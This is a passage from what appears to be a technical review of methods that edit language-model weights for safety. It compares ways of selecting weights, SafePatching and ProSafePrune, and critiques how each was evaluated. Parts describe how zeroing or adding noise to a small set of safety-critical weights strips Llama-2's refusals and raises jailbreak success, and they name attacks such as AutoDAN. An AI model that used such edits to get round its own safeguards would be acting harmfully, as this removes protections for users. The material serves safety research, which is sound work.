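Here $S^{s}(q)$ contains the top $q$% of weights by safety score and $S^{u}(p)$ the top $p$% by utility score. The mask contains the weights in $S^{s}(q)$ that are not in $S^{u}(p)$. Both scores use the same formula, either SNIP or Wanda. Wei and colleagues compute the safety scores on harmful AdvBench instructions that Llama-2-7B-Chat refused, and the utility scores on ordinary instructions and answers from Alpaca, a public training set, after filtering out anything related to safety. When they set the selected weights to zero, Llama-2's chat models lost most of their refusals but little of their utility.

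The size of the mask depends on how much the two lists overlap. Suppose a row has 4,096 weights and the editor sets both $p$ and $q$ to 5, so each list contains 205 weights. If the rankings are unrelated, the lists share about ten weights and 195 remain, but if the rankings are identical, none remain. An editor therefore can't fix the number of weights in advance by choosing $q$. Wei and colleagues searched over values of both $p$ and $q$ between 0.1 and 90.

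Set difference uses only a weight's position in each ranking. It removes a weight just inside the top $p$% for utility from the mask, however much that weight matters for safety, but keeps one just outside, even if their utility scores are nearly the same. The subtraction also makes the selection less reproducible. Li and colleagues applied SNIP to ten safety datasets, and in one case subtracting the utility weights reduced the overlap between the selections from 0.29 to 0.18.

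### Requiring a minimum ratio

Another rule comes from machine unlearning, the attempt to make a trained model forget particular training examples. Foster, Schoepf and Brintrup (2023), in *Fast Machine Unlearning Without Retraining Through Selective Synaptic Dampening*, compute each weight's Fisher information twice, once on the examples to forget and once on all the training data. They select weight $i$ if

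$$F_{\text{forget},i} > \alpha\, F_{\text{all},i}$$

With $\alpha = 3$, a weight must be more than three times as important for the examples to be forgotten as for the training data in general in order to be changed. Without this comparison, an editor might zero every weight that has any importance for those examples. That would erase the examples but also ruin the model, since most weights have some importance for almost any example.

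Foster and colleagues point out that a plain cut-off treats a weight slightly above the threshold in the same way as one far above it. They therefore shrink the selected weights instead of deleting them:

$$\theta_i \leftarrow \beta_i\,\theta_i, \qquad \beta_i = \min\!\left(\gamma\,\frac{F_{\text{all},i}}{F_{\text{forget},i}},\ 1\right)$$

The constant $\gamma$ controls how much the weights shrink. If $\gamma = 1$, a weight with a ratio of 4 keeps a quarter of its value and one with a ratio of 100 keeps a hundredth. A jump remains at the threshold, because a weight with a ratio of 2.9 keeps its full value while one with a ratio of 3.1 loses two thirds. Setting $\gamma$ equal to $\alpha$ would remove the jump, since $\beta_i$ would then be 1 at the threshold and fall smoothly above it.

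The method suits repeated edits because the developer can compute $F_{\text{all}}$ once, store it and discard the training data. Each later request then requires computing only the importance for the new examples. But Foster and colleagues tested the method on image classifiers, so their results don't show how well it works for unsafe answers from a language model. For a safety patch, the examples to forget would be harmful answers. Using refusals instead would shrink the weights that produce them and make the model less safe.

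A ratio can also select weights that hardly matter. The table gives safety and utility scores for three weights, on the same arbitrary scale.

| Weight | Safety score | Utility score | Ratio | Safety minus utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| B | 9 | 9 | 1 | 0 |
| C | 1 | 0.1 | 10 | 0.9 |

A ratio threshold of 3 selects A and C. Weight A is a good choice because it matters a lot for safety and much less for utility. Weight C matters little for either and passes only because its utility score is close to zero. Changing C would do almost nothing for safety, yet the shrinking rule would reduce it more than A. The ratio is also unreliable when both scores are small. If the calibration data had given C a utility score of 0.4 instead of 0.1, its ratio would have been 2.5, below the threshold.

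Adding a second condition, such as a safety score of at least 5, fixes this and leaves only A. Set difference already includes such a condition, because a weight must first be in the top $q$% for safety. It also selects only A when it takes the two weights with the highest safety scores and removes the one with the highest utility score.

The right value of $\alpha$ depends on the score. Fisher information averages squared gradients, so a ratio of 3 corresponds to gradients that are typically 1.7 times as large. The same threshold would be much stricter for a score based on unsquared gradients.

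### Subtracting a penalty

Eswar and colleagues let safety and utility trade off against each other. Their score for row $i$ is

$$S_i = C_i - \lambda\, r_i$$

where $C_i$ is the contrast between the row's rank on harmful prompts and its rank on harmless ones. The second term is a penalty: $r_i$ is the row's percentile rank within its layer for predicting ordinary Wikipedia text, and $\lambda$ sets how heavily that counts. With $\lambda = 0.5$, a row with a contrast of 0.70 and a language rank of 0.90 scores 0.25. A row with a contrast of only 0.40 but a language rank of 0.10 scores 0.35, so the editor would select it first.

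Using ranks puts both terms on a comparable scale. With raw scores, the effect of $\lambda$ depends on the units, so multiplying every utility score by ten has the same effect as multiplying $\lambda$ by ten. In the three-weight example, $\lambda = 0.5$ gives scores of 7 for A, 4.5 for B and 0.95 for C, while $\lambda = 1$ gives 6, 0 and 0.9. A ranks first both times, but an editor who changes two weights would choose A and B with $\lambda = 0.5$, and A and C with $\lambda = 1$. However, ranks hide the size of the differences. If a few rows are far more important for language than the rest, their ranks are still only slightly higher than those of the rows just below them.

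Unlike set difference, a penalty doesn't exclude any row outright. A row with a contrast of 0.90 and the highest language rank in its layer still scores 0.40 when $\lambda = 0.5$. This helps if the row is essential to the unsafe behaviour, but an editor then has to check the model's language after the edit.

### Where the cut-off applies

The "top 1%" can mean the top 1% of weights in a row, a matrix, a layer or the whole model. Suppose two matrices have 1,000 weights each, and the 20 weights that matter most for safety are all in one of them. A single cut-off across both matrices selects those 20. A separate cut-off for each matrix selects ten from each, so it replaces ten of the most important weights with less important ones. But the single cut-off works only if the scores in the two matrices are comparable. If the gradients in one matrix are ten times larger for reasons unrelated to safety,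 the single cut-off may select all 20 weights from that matrix.

Wei and colleagues rank weights within each row, so the top 1% in an attention matrix of Llama-2-7B is about 41 of the 4,096 weights in every row. This leaves most of the weights behind each output value unchanged, but it also changes weights in rows and layers that may have no role in safety.

Other methods apply their cut-offs to each matrix. One of them, the safety-neuron method, measures the effect of removing each neuron. In the settings Li and colleagues describe, it takes the top 1,000 neurons in each query, key and value matrix and the top 2,000 in each up and down matrix for each harmful prompt, then keeps only the neurons that appear on the list for every prompt. Adding prompts can shorten the final list but not lengthen it, so the number of selected neurons depends on the size of the calibration set as well as on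 the cut-off.

*On the importance of multiple training seeds for evaluating machine unlearning* (2025) describes a later version of the ratio rule that divides each ratio by the largest one in its layer. If the largest ratio is 100 in one layer and 5 in another, a threshold of 0.5 selects weights with ratios above 50 in the first layer and above 2.5 in the second. Any threshold below 1 therefore selects at least one weight from every layer, even a layer in which no weight is specific to the behaviour.

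Eswar and colleagues also rank rows within layers, but then pool the resulting scores across the model, so layers can still contribute unequally. If a layer's rows have nearly the same ranks on harmful and harmless prompts, all its contrasts are close to zero and few of its rows reach the top of the pooled list.

Qi and colleagues apply one cut-off to the whole model, although they score only one layer at a time. To find the top 1%, they sample about 1% of the weights in each layer and estimate the score that separates the top 1.5% from the rest. They keep the weights that score above that estimate and sort only those to find the exact top 1%. The extra half per cent is a margin in case the estimate is too high.

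The scope of the cut-off can also make part of a score irrelevant. If all weights in a matrix share one standard deviation, as seems likely for ESI, a cut-off applied per matrix or per row selects the same weights as the gradient alone would.

### Searching for the best setting

Eswar and colleagues tested row selectors, the methods that rank rows for editing, using many combinations of penalty and share of rows. They set rows that promote compliance to zero, without further training, and made a separate edit for each of five domains: hate, crime, adult content, medical matters and legal matters. The prompts come from CAST, a dataset that pairs each harmful request with a similar harmless one.

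For each model, selector and domain, they tried 36 settings, combining six values of $\lambda$ from 0.2 to 0.8 with six shares of rows from 0.5% to 10%. They kept only the settings under which the model refused at most 10% of the matched harmless prompts and had a perplexity of at most 100. Among these, they chose the one with the highest refusal rate on harmful prompts. If no setting qualified, they relaxed the 10% limit in steps. This happened in one of 70 cases, for adult content on Llama-3.1-8B with integrated gradients.

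The perplexity limit is very loose. The unedited Llama-3.1-8B has a perplexity of about 11, so an edit could raise it ninefold and still qualify. There was no limit on the loss of mathematical ability or knowledge.

The penalty helped in the settings reported for hate prompts. With relevance propagation and 2% of rows, raising $\lambda$ from 0.3 to 0.5 lowered perplexity from 21 to 13 and raised the refusal rate from 70.4% to 81.4%, probably because the model has to write coherently to produce a recognisable refusal. The refusal rate was 80.0% at 0.7 and 0.8, so the exact value mattered little between 0.5 and 0.8. Eswar and colleagues state that perplexity collapses without the penalty, but the lowest $\lambda$ in their published comparison is 0.3.

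#### Were the settings chosen on the test prompts?

Eswar and colleagues ranked the rows using contrasts calculated from CAST's training prompts, but they chose among the 36 settings using the test prompts. The search maximised the refusal rate on 500 harmful test prompts, and the paper reports that same rate as its result. They also checked the 10% limit on the same 500 harmless test prompts that the paper uses to report needless refusals.

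The best of many measurements usually looks better than it should, because it is partly luck. The effect on the refusal rate is probably small. If the true rate is 85%, the result on 500 prompts has a standard deviation of about 1.6 points. The best of 36 equally good settings would look about three points too high if their errors were independent, and less in practice because all the settings are tested on the same prompts. An error of that size can't explain an increase from 48.8% to more than 80%.

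The low rate of needless refusals calls for more caution because the search discarded any setting above 10%, so any setting it chose had to have a rate of 10% or lower. Testing whether the edited model still answers harmless requests in general requires prompts that played no part in the search. A cleaner design would use half of the test prompts to choose the setting and the other half to report the result.

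### What the edits did to Llama-3.1-8B

The hate and crime edits used relevance propagation, integrated gradients or a combination that averages their rankings. With these edits, refusal rates were 82–95% on harmful requests and at most 8% on the matched harmless prompts. The table gives the results for relevance propagation in all five domains.

| Domain | Rows set to zero | Harmful prompts refused | Matched harmless prompts refused | OR-Bench-Hard prompts refused | Perplexity | GSM8K accuracy |
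|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | 2% | 82.4% | 0.4% | 78% | 13 | 29.2% |
| Crime | 2% | 90.8% | 0.8% | 88% | 13 | 18.8% |
| Adult | 1% | 48.6% | 0.8% | 68% | 13 | 22.7% |
| Medical | 10% | 74.2% | 2.8% | 62% | 40 | 0% |
| Legal | 10% | 48.0% | 4.2% | 68% | 50 | 0% |

The unedited model refused about 30% of OR-Bench-Hard, a set of harmless but borderline questions, and solved 51.0% of the GSM8K mathematics problems. Across the three selection methods, the hate and crime edits raised refusals on OR-Bench-Hard to between 66% and 88%, and the range across all five domains was 57% to 88%. With the hate edit in the table, the model refused 78% of the borderline questions but only 0.4% of the matched harmless prompts, so an editor who relied on the matched prompts would have concluded that the edit caused almost no over-refusal.

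That edit was also meant for one domain, but OR-Bench-Hard covers many, so the selected rows seem to control a more general readiness to comply with anything that looks risky. This also fits the results on SORRY-Bench, which has 45 categories of harmful request. The model refused 76% to 98% of its prompts after the hate and crime edits. The wider effect was even stronger in Qwen3-8B, an Alibaba model that refused 60% of OR-Bench-Hard before editing. The hate and crime edits from relevance propagation raised this to 99% and 100%.

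The hate and crime edits also lowered GSM8K accuracy by 22 to 34 points, a loss of between two fifths and two thirds of the model's correct answers. Scores on the MMLU knowledge test fell by only 6 to 9 points, and perplexity rose by only 2 to 4. The language penalty probably explains this pattern, because it protects rows that help predict Wikipedia text, which contains little step-by-step arithmetic. Adding worked mathematics problems to the utility data would be an obvious change to try.

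### Why medical and legal requests took more rows

Eswar and colleagues attribute the difference between domains to signal density, the share of rows whose contrast $C_i$ is above 0.5 or below −0.5. With relevance propagation on Llama-3.1-8B, this density is 5.8% for hate, 4.8% for crime, 2.8% for adult content, 2.4% for medical requests and 1.9% for legal ones. When the density is low, few rows respond differently to harmful and harmless prompts, so only a few rows at the top of the ranking are specific to harmful prompts.

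This explains the damage from the medical and legal edits. The legal edit set 10% of rows to zero, but only 1.9% had a strong contrast in either direction, so at least four fifths of the deleted rows had a weak contrast. Each of these contributed little to the model's refusals, but many contributed to its other abilities. After the medical edit, the model failed every GSM8K problem and scored about 23% on MMLU, where guessing among four options gives 25%. Perplexity in both domains rose sharply once the edits set more than 5% of rows to zero.

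The density is useful because an editor can calculate it before changing anything, and on this model it separates the edits that needed few rows from those that needed many. Among the 15 edits by the three attribution methods, the search settled on 2% of rows or fewer whenever the density was at least 2.78%, and on 7.5% or more whenever it was at most 2.68%. With integrated gradients, the medical and legal densities were 3.6% and 3.1%, and 1% of rows was enough to reach refusal rates of 57.6% and 54.0%. Perplexity stayed at 13, but the model refused 9% to 10% of the matched harmless prompts and its GSM8K accuracy fell to 18% and 6%. The number of rows needed for medical and legal requests therefore depends on the method that ranks the rows.

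The same boundary doesn't hold on other models. On Llama-3.2-3B, relevance propagation gave a density of 5.5% for hate and 2.2% for legal requests, yet the search chose 5% of rows for hate and 1% for legal. Part of the problem is that the search chooses among the settings within its limits by refusal rate alone. It would choose a setting with 10% of rows and a perplexity of 50 over one with 1% of rows and a perplexity of 13 to raise the refusal rate by one percentage point.

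Density seems to be a better guide to how much refusal an edit can achieve. On Llama-3.2-1B with relevance propagation, ranking the five domains by density gives the same order as ranking them by final refusal rate, which runs from 75.2% for hate down to 20.0% for legal. But the unedited model already refused 44% of hate prompts and only 2% of legal ones, so high density may partly show that a model has already learned to tell harmful requests in that domain from harmless ones.

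### How the effect grows with the share of weights

Qi and colleagues varied the share of weights they added noise to, from 0.1% to 5%. The table shows the attack success rate on HarmBench for four of their instruction-tuned models when they added noise to the weights with the highest ESI.

| Model | No noise | 0.1% | 0.5% | 1% | 3% | 5% | Random 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 15.3% | 42.4% | 56.2% | 59.1% | 61.3% | 62.0% | 16.5% |
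| Qwen2.5-14B | 13.0% | 26.3% | 30.7% | 37.1% | 40.8% | 45.2% | 13.6% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 20.1% | 53.5% | 58.3% | 66.8% | 70.6% | 75.1% | 22.8% |
| Qwen3-235B | 9.1% | 27.6% | 30.2% | 33.1% | 37.9% | 41.1% | 9.9% |

The first 0.1% of weights has by far the largest effect for its size. In all seven instruction-tuned models tested, adding noise to these weights produced between 41% and 61% of the increase in attack success rate that came from adding noise to 5% of weights. Llama-3-8B's attack success rate barely changes beyond 1%, while Qwen2.5-14B's is still rising at 5%. The curves have no obvious point at which safety weights end and other weights begin, so a cut-off of 1% is a convention.

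The quality of the score matters more than a moderate change in the share of weights changed. On Llama-3-8B, adding noise to weights chosen by SNIP raised attack success to 37.6% when 1% of weights were changed and 44.0% when 3% were. Adding noise to just 0.1% of weights chosen by ESI did more harm than SNIP at 1% and came close to SNIP at 3%. Comparing the shares that two editors changed is therefore not very informative unless they used the same score.

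This test measured how easily noise destroys safety, but a patch has to improve it. Qi and colleagues also trained the selected weights of Llama-3-8B's base version, which has had no safety training, on harmful requests paired with refusals. They trained for 100 steps on 800 examples and left all other weights unchanged. Updating the top 1% by ESI cut attack success on HarmBench from 41.2% to 9.1%, while updating a random 1% cut it only to 35.0%. (Their main results table gives 5.2% and 32.7% for what appears to be the same experiment.) Updating 5% lowered attack success to about 6%, so most of the gain again came from a small share of the weights.

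Training all the weights reduced attack success to 4.0%, only slightly lower than the 5.2% for selective training. In the instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-14B, full training also lowered scores on mathematics, knowledge and coding tests, whereas selective training left them close to the original. On these measures, there was little reason to update more than 1%. But the training data contained only refusals, and Qi and colleagues didn't test whether the model had started to refuse harmless requests, so the share with the lowest attack success could still be a poor choice overall.

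Adding noise to a random 5% of weights hardly changed safety, but training a random 5% cut attack success to somewhat above 20%, about half its starting value. Training can adjust each weight in a useful direction, so the model can learn some refusals even when the weights are badly chosen.

Setting weights to zero does much more damage than training them. When Eswar and colleagues deleted a random 0.5% to 1% of rows in Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K accuracy fell from 51.0% to 7.7% or lower. Deleting a share of weights that would be modest for training can therefore ruin a model, so editors need to choose the share separately for each kind of edit.

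### What no threshold can fix

Changing the cut-off doesn't fix a bad ranking. Selecting rows by average activation made Llama-3.1-8B refuse fewer hate prompts, even at the best setting Eswar and colleagues found. Only 0.01% of rows had a strong contrast under that score, so the top of the list contained almost no useful rows.

A threshold also can't protect an ability that is missing from the calibration data. A row the model needs for arithmetic but not for Wikipedia text gets a low utility score and looks safe to delete. Deleting a smaller share of rows makes it less likely that this row is deleted, but it also weakens the whole edit.

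Scores usually describe the effect of changing one weight or row, whereas a patch changes thousands or millions together. Suppose two rows can each produce the same refusal. Removing either one changes nothing because the other still produces the refusal, so both score zero when rows are removed one at a time, even though removing both would eliminate the refusal. If two rows were redundant for arithmetic in the same way, both would fall below any utility threshold and be classed as safe to delete, and the editor would discover the damage only by testing the finished model.

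Some weights score high for both safety and utility, such as B, which scores 9 on each. Including B in the mask risks damaging other abilities, but leaving it out gives up one of the strongest available effects on safety. Changing $q$, $\alpha$ or $\lambda$ can move B in or out of the mask, but the model will still use B for both safety and utility.

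## Can one patch reduce both unsafe answers and needless refusals?

Training Llama-2-7B-Chat in reverse on harmful answers made it safer, but also made it refuse many more harmless questions. Zhao and colleagues measured this side effect and proposed SafePatching to avoid it. SafePatching adds two weight differences to the model at once, one that makes harmful answers less probable and one that makes the model less likely to refuse. The two partly cancel wherever they move the same weight in opposite directions, so most of the method is about choosing which changes to keep from each.

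### Making the two differences

Zhao and colleagues trained two copies of the same model using the same data, about 500 harmful questions on which jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's refusals) had already succeeded. They trained the first copy in reverse on the harmful answers, but only briefly, because too much of this training makes a model produce blank or meaningless text. They trained the second copy to stop refusing. The first copy's difference from the original weights $\theta$ is the safety difference $\Delta_S$, and the second copy's is the over-refusal difference $\Delta_R$.

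Neither copy was shown any borderline harmless questions. The method assumes that needless and justified refusals have a common source, so that weakening refusal in general also removes the needless ones. Adding the over-refusal difference alone weakened both kinds of refusal. The model refused nothing in XSTest or OKTest, but attacks succeeded 81% of the time instead of 24%. An editor can therefore add only a small amount of it, alongside the safety difference.

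### Choosing which changes to keep

SafePatching first keeps each entry in the two differences with probability $p$ and sets the rest to zero. This step comes from DARE, a method for merging fine-tuned models, and is possible because fine-tuning differences are highly redundant. With $p = 0.3$ and independent draws, 9% of the weights receive both changes, 42% receive one and 49% keep their original value.

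A purely random choice would drop most of the important changes too, so SafePatching protects a small set of them. It ranks the entries of each difference by SNIP (gradient times size) on the harmful data. If $T_S(a)$ is the top $a$% for the safety difference and $T_R(b)$ the top $b$% for the over-refusal difference, the method always keeps

$$K = T_S(a) \setminus T_R(b)$$

and then adds randomly chosen entries until it has kept a share $p$ of the whole difference. Zhao and colleagues set $a$ to 3 and $b$ to 2, so $K$ contains between 1% and 3% of the weights, depending on how much the two top sets overlap. Their formula defines $K$ only for the safety difference, but their map of important weights shows a set for each. The over-refusal difference therefore probably protects the entries that are in its own top set and outside the other.

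The paper's main text and appendix describe the SNIP score slightly differently. The main text multiplies the gradient by the corresponding entry of the weight difference, which estimates the effect of undoing that one change. The appendix multiplies it by the model's own weight, as in ordinary SNIP. The first version suits the task better because the editor is deciding whether to keep a change, and only the second could give a high score to a large weight that fine-tuning hardly moved.

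In Llama-2-7B-Chat, the protected safety entries are mostly in the feed-forward blocks of the middle layers, while the protected over-refusal entries are mostly in the attention blocks of the lower layers. Zhao and colleagues think this separation is why the two patches can coexist. But the method creates part of the separation, because the subtraction removes any entry that ranks high in both.

### Rescaling the changes

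Dropping 70% of the entries would weaken the patch, so SafePatching divides the remaining ones by $p$:

$$\theta_{\text{patched}} = \theta + \frac{\alpha\,\tilde{\Delta}_S + \beta\,\tilde{\Delta}_R}{p}$$

The tildes mark the thinned differences, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set their strengths. With $p = 0.3$ and a strength of 1, a change of 0.02 becomes 0.067 if the method keeps it and 0 otherwise. The average over many random draws equals the original change, $0.3 \times 0.067 = 0.02$.

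An output value adds up thousands of such changes, so the random errors largely average out. If all 4,096 entries in a row change the output by the same amount in the same direction, the typical error is about 2.4% of the total. The relative error is larger when the contributions partly cancel.

SafePatching roughly preserves the average change only for entries that it keeps or drops at random. It amplifies protected changes as well as keeping them, so a protected entry is always 0.067, more than three times its original value. If 3% of the entries are protected, the method can keep only 27.8% of the rest without exceeding 30% overall, and the average for the rest falls to about 93% of the original change.

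Zhao and colleagues used $p = 0.3$, $a = 3$ and $b = 2$ on all four of their models and tuned only the strengths. The last two columns show the formula's effect on an entry that the method keeps.

| Model | $\alpha$ | $\beta$ | Kept safety change multiplied by | Kept over-refusal change multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 1 | 0.2 | 3.33 | 0.67 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 1 | 0.1 | 3.33 | 0.33 |
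| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 1 | 0.15 | 3.33 | 0.50 |
| Gemma-1.1-7B | 0.01 | 0.5 | 0.03 | 1.67 |

The amplification therefore applies in full to the safety difference on three models. On those models, the over-refusal difference is so weak that even its protected entries shrink. The patch for Google's Gemma instead contains on average 1% of the safety difference and 50% of the over-refusal difference, yet attack success still fell sharply. Either reverse training had moved Gemma's weights very far or the printed value of $\alpha$ is wrong.

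The strengths need tuning because one difference can be much larger than the other. *Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging* (2026) describes merges of a model trained to refuse with one trained to classify prompts. The refusal difference was four to five times larger in each layer, and every merged model kept the refusal behaviour but largely lost the ability to classify. But Zhao and colleagues found that large values of $\alpha$ and $\beta$ could make a model's answers meaningless, especially on Mistral and Gemma.

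### Results on Llama-2-7B-Chat

Zhao and colleagues tested four jailbreak methods on 100 AdvBench questions from the training stage and 50 new ones. The patch cut attack success from 24% to 7.25% of 400 attempts on the training questions, and from 21% to 7.5% of 200 attempts on the new ones. The new questions are the better test, and the drop there is too large to be chance. Average utility rose from 40.35 to 40.42, and the MT-Bench conversation score from 6.01 to 6.14.

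The evidence on needless refusals is weaker. In the main results, needless refusals on XSTest fall from 8% to 3.33%, but the appendix gives 7.60% for the same patched model. XSTest has 250 safe prompts, so 8% is 20 prompts and 7.60% is 19, but 3.33% is not a whole number of prompts. Averaging over the three human annotators could produce 3.33%, but SafePatching's XSTest results on the other three models all correspond to whole numbers of prompts. The 7.60% figure is therefore more likely to be correct, which would mean the patch removed one needless refusal.

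On OKTest's 300 questions, the refusal rate falls from 4.67% to 2.33% in both tables, or from 14 refusals to 7. Across the two tests, this model refuses 8 fewer of the 550 prompts after patching, or about 19 fewer if the lower XSTest figure is right. The annotators did not count partial refusals.

### Does the selection rule help?

The next table compares SafePatching with simpler ways of using the same differences. Task arithmetic adds both differences at chosen strengths. TIES-Merging drops small changes and resolves sign conflicts before adding. Both methods include random retention but no protected set. The intersection variant protects the entries in both top sets instead of the difference between them.

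| Version | Attack success, training questions | Attack success, new questions | Needless refusals out of 550 | Average utility | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 24.00% | 21.00% | 34 | 40.35 | 6.01 |
| Safety difference alone | 11.25% | 7.00% | 64 | 39.27 | 5.88 |
| Task arithmetic | 7.50% | 7.50% | 43 | 40.34 | 6.08 |
| TIES-Merging | 12.00% | 11.00% | 38 | 40.43 | 6.09 |
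| Intersection variant | 10.75% | 10.25% | 32 | 39.79 | 6.03 |
| No random retention | 8.00% | 8.50% | 41 | 40.41 | 5.78 |
| SafePatching | 7.25% | 7.50% | 26 | 40.42 | 6.14 |

The refusal counts are converted from the published percentages, using 7.60% for SafePatching on XSTest. The lower figure would give about 15 refusals instead of 26. For the alternatives, the paper seems to have swapped its XSTest and OKTest columns. It lists task arithmetic at 7.33% on XSTest and 8.40% on OKTest, but neither gives a whole number of prompts. If the columns are switched back, the percentages match 22 of OKTest's 300 questions and 21 of XSTest's 250. This correction hardly changes the totals.

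The safety difference alone nearly doubled the needless refusals, so the second difference is clearly useful. The selection rule adds less. Task arithmetic matched SafePatching's attack success on new questions and allowed one more successful attack on the training questions, 30 against 29. SafePatching's main advantage over task arithmetic is that it produced 17 fewer needless refusals, with 15 of that reduction on OKTest.

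Subtracting one top set from the other may not have produced even that advantage. The intersection variant protects the entries that should conflict most, yet it refused only six more harmless prompts than SafePatching and fewer than the unedited model. Zhao and colleagues also tried nine combinations of $a$ and $b$ on each model and found similar results. A different random draw would keep different entries, so an editor would have to repeat each version several times to separate the rule's effect from chance.

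The version without random retention is also hard to interpret. If the method keeps every entry, $p$ is 1, so it no longer rescales anything or treats the protected set differently. It then just adds the two differences, and its results are close to those of task arithmetic. Its lower MT-Bench score could come from losing either the random thinning or the amplification of the protected entries.

### Results on the other three models

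The other models give better evidence that one patch can serve both aims. Each cell shows the result before and after the patch.

| Model | Attack success, training questions | Attack success, new questions | XSTest refusals | OKTest refusals | Average utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 12.5% → 4.75% | 18.5% → 13.5% | 2.8% → 1.6% | 9.67% → 6.33% | 59.31 → 59.39 |
| Gemma-1.1-7B | 24.5% → 1.75% | 34.0% → 15.0% | 28.8% → 16.0% | 23.33% → 14.67% | 51.16 → 51.27 |
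| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 75.0% → 6.75% | 69.5% → 15.5% | 14.0% → 5.2% | 6.33% → 3.33% | 45.67 → 45.29 |

Gemma refused 72 of XSTest's 250 prompts before the patch and 40 after it, and Mistral's refusals fell from 35 to 13. Attack success on new questions fell by more than half on both models. Changes of this size are very unlikely to be due to chance. Llama-3's refusals on XSTest fell only from seven to four.

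Some attacks still worked after the patch, though the averages don't show it. AutoDAN, which evolves jailbreak prompts through many rounds of rewriting, succeeded on 92% of new questions against the original Mistral and 56% against the patched version. On Gemma, the success rate of in-context attacks, which put examples of harmful answers in the prompt, fell from 29% to zero on the questions used to train the patch but only from 46% to 40% on new ones. Part of the patch's effect was therefore specific to its training questions.

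Zhao and colleagues also compare SafePatching with earlier correction methods on each model. The Llama-3 comparison is unreliable because several of the table rows for the earlier methods repeat the Llama-2 figures.

### Removing directions instead of entries

SafePatching selects individual weight entries. In the more recent *ProSafePrune*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026) instead remove low-rank components and aim only to reduce over-refusal. They observe that a harmless request such as "how to kill the lights in the room" resembles a harmful one inside the model. They call such prompts pseudo-harmful and try to remove the part of the weights that makes them look harmful.

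They collect 200 harmful, 200 ordinary harmless and 200 pseudo-harmful prompts. For each matrix in a chosen layer, they average the output over a prompt's tokens, which gives one vector per prompt. Singular value decomposition then finds, for each group, the 16 directions that best reproduce its vectors. If the columns of $U$ are a group's directions, the projection $\Pi = UU^\top$ keeps only the part of an output that lies along them.

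The edit combines the projections for pseudo-harmful ($p$), harmful ($u$) and harmless ($s$) prompts:

$$\Omega = (I-\Pi_s)\,\Pi_u\,\Pi_p, \qquad W' = (I-\lambda\Omega)\,W$$

The factors of $\Omega$ apply from right to left. They first keep what pseudo-harmful outputs have in common, then keep only the part that overlaps with harmful outputs, and finally remove whatever also appears in harmless outputs. The edit subtracts $\lambda$ times the result.

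Suppose an output has three values, 3, 2 and 1. Harmful and pseudo-harmful prompts both use the first two directions, and harmless prompts use the second. $\Omega$ keeps only the first value, and the edit with $\lambda = 0.9$ removes 90% of it, so the output becomes 0.3, 2 and 1. The edit also changes a harmful prompt's output from 5, 0 and 4 to 0.5, 0 and 4. The model can then still recognise the request as harmful only if the third value, or something elsewhere in the model, carries enough of the signal.

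In an experiment by Chen and colleagues on Llama-2-7B, including $\Pi_p$ made the model refuse more harmful requests but answer fewer borderline questions. Without $\Pi_p$, the patch removed harmful directions whether or not pseudo-harmful prompts used them. The model then answered 90.5% of the borderline questions tested from OR-Bench-Hard, but refused only 79.5% of harmful requests from AdvBench and 71% from JailbreakBench. With $\Pi_p$, it answered 73.0% of the OR-Bench-Hard questions and refused 98.5% of the AdvBench requests and 94% of the JailbreakBench requests.

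The same algebra can serve different aims. ProFS, a method described in *A Systematic Study of Training-Free Methods for Trustworthy Large Language Models* (2026), also multiplies weight matrices by a projection, but it removes directions associated with toxic text so that the model produces less of it.

#### How well it works, and what it costs in safety

The table gives the results for all seven models. The average covers OR-Bench-Hard, XSTest, OKTest and PHTest, another set of pseudo-harmful prompts.

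| Model | OR-Bench-Hard answered | Average answered, four tests | AdvBench refused | JailbreakBench refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 11.0% → 73.0% | 49.2% → 84.5% | 100% → 98.5% | 96% → 94% |
| Llama-2-13B | 9.5% → 52.0% | 49.4% → 74.9% | 100% → 99.5% | 97% → 96% |
| Llama-2-70B | 6.5% → 68.5% | 52.6% → 78.3% | 100% → 98.5% | 90% → 86% |
| Llama-3-8B | 33.0% → 71.0% | 73.3% → 86.8% | 99% → 96.5% | 95% → 93% |
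| Qwen2.5-7B | 83.5% → 91.0% | 89.0% → 92.2% | 99.5% → 98.5% | 92% → 88% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 86.0% → 93.0% | 89.7% → 92.2% | 99.5% → 99.5% | 92% → 88% |
| Qwen3-32B | 75.5% → 80.0% | 89.6% → 91.1% | 99.5% → 99.5% | 93% → 94% |

The reduction in over-refusal is much larger than SafePatching's on Llama-2-7B, and it was measured on more prompts. On OR-Bench-Hard alone, the model answered 146 of 200 questions instead of 22. The pseudo-harmful prompts used to define the edit also come from OR-Bench, which may inflate the gain on that test, but the gains on the other three tests are also large. Models that already answered most borderline questions improved little.

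After the edit, models refused slightly fewer harmful requests. JailbreakBench results are based on 100 requests per model, so a fall from 92% to 88% on one model is a difference of four requests and could be chance. But JailbreakBench refusals fell on six of the seven models, and AdvBench refusals fell on five and rose on none. Raising $\lambda$ also reduces refusals of both harmful and harmless requests. On Qwen2.5-14B, going from no edit to the full edit lowered JailbreakBench refusals from 92% to 85% and raised the share of harmless OR-Bench-Hard requests answered from 86% to 95.5%.

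These safety tests are also easier than SafePatching's. The unedited Llama-2-7B refused every AdvBench request in these tests, whereas jailbreaks built from AdvBench questions succeeded 21% to 24% of the time in SafePatching's. Chen and colleagues therefore appear to have tested mostly undisguised requests. A model that has lost part of its harmfulness signal could still refuse those requests but be easier to fool with disguised ones.

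The models remained about as capable after patching. On Llama-2-7B, MMLU rose from 37.1% to 39.6% and GSM8K from 23.0% to 25.5%, while on Qwen2.5-7B GSM8K fell from 89.5% to 87.5%. Each GSM8K result is based on 200 problems, so Llama gained five correct answers and Qwen lost four.

#### Where the edit applies

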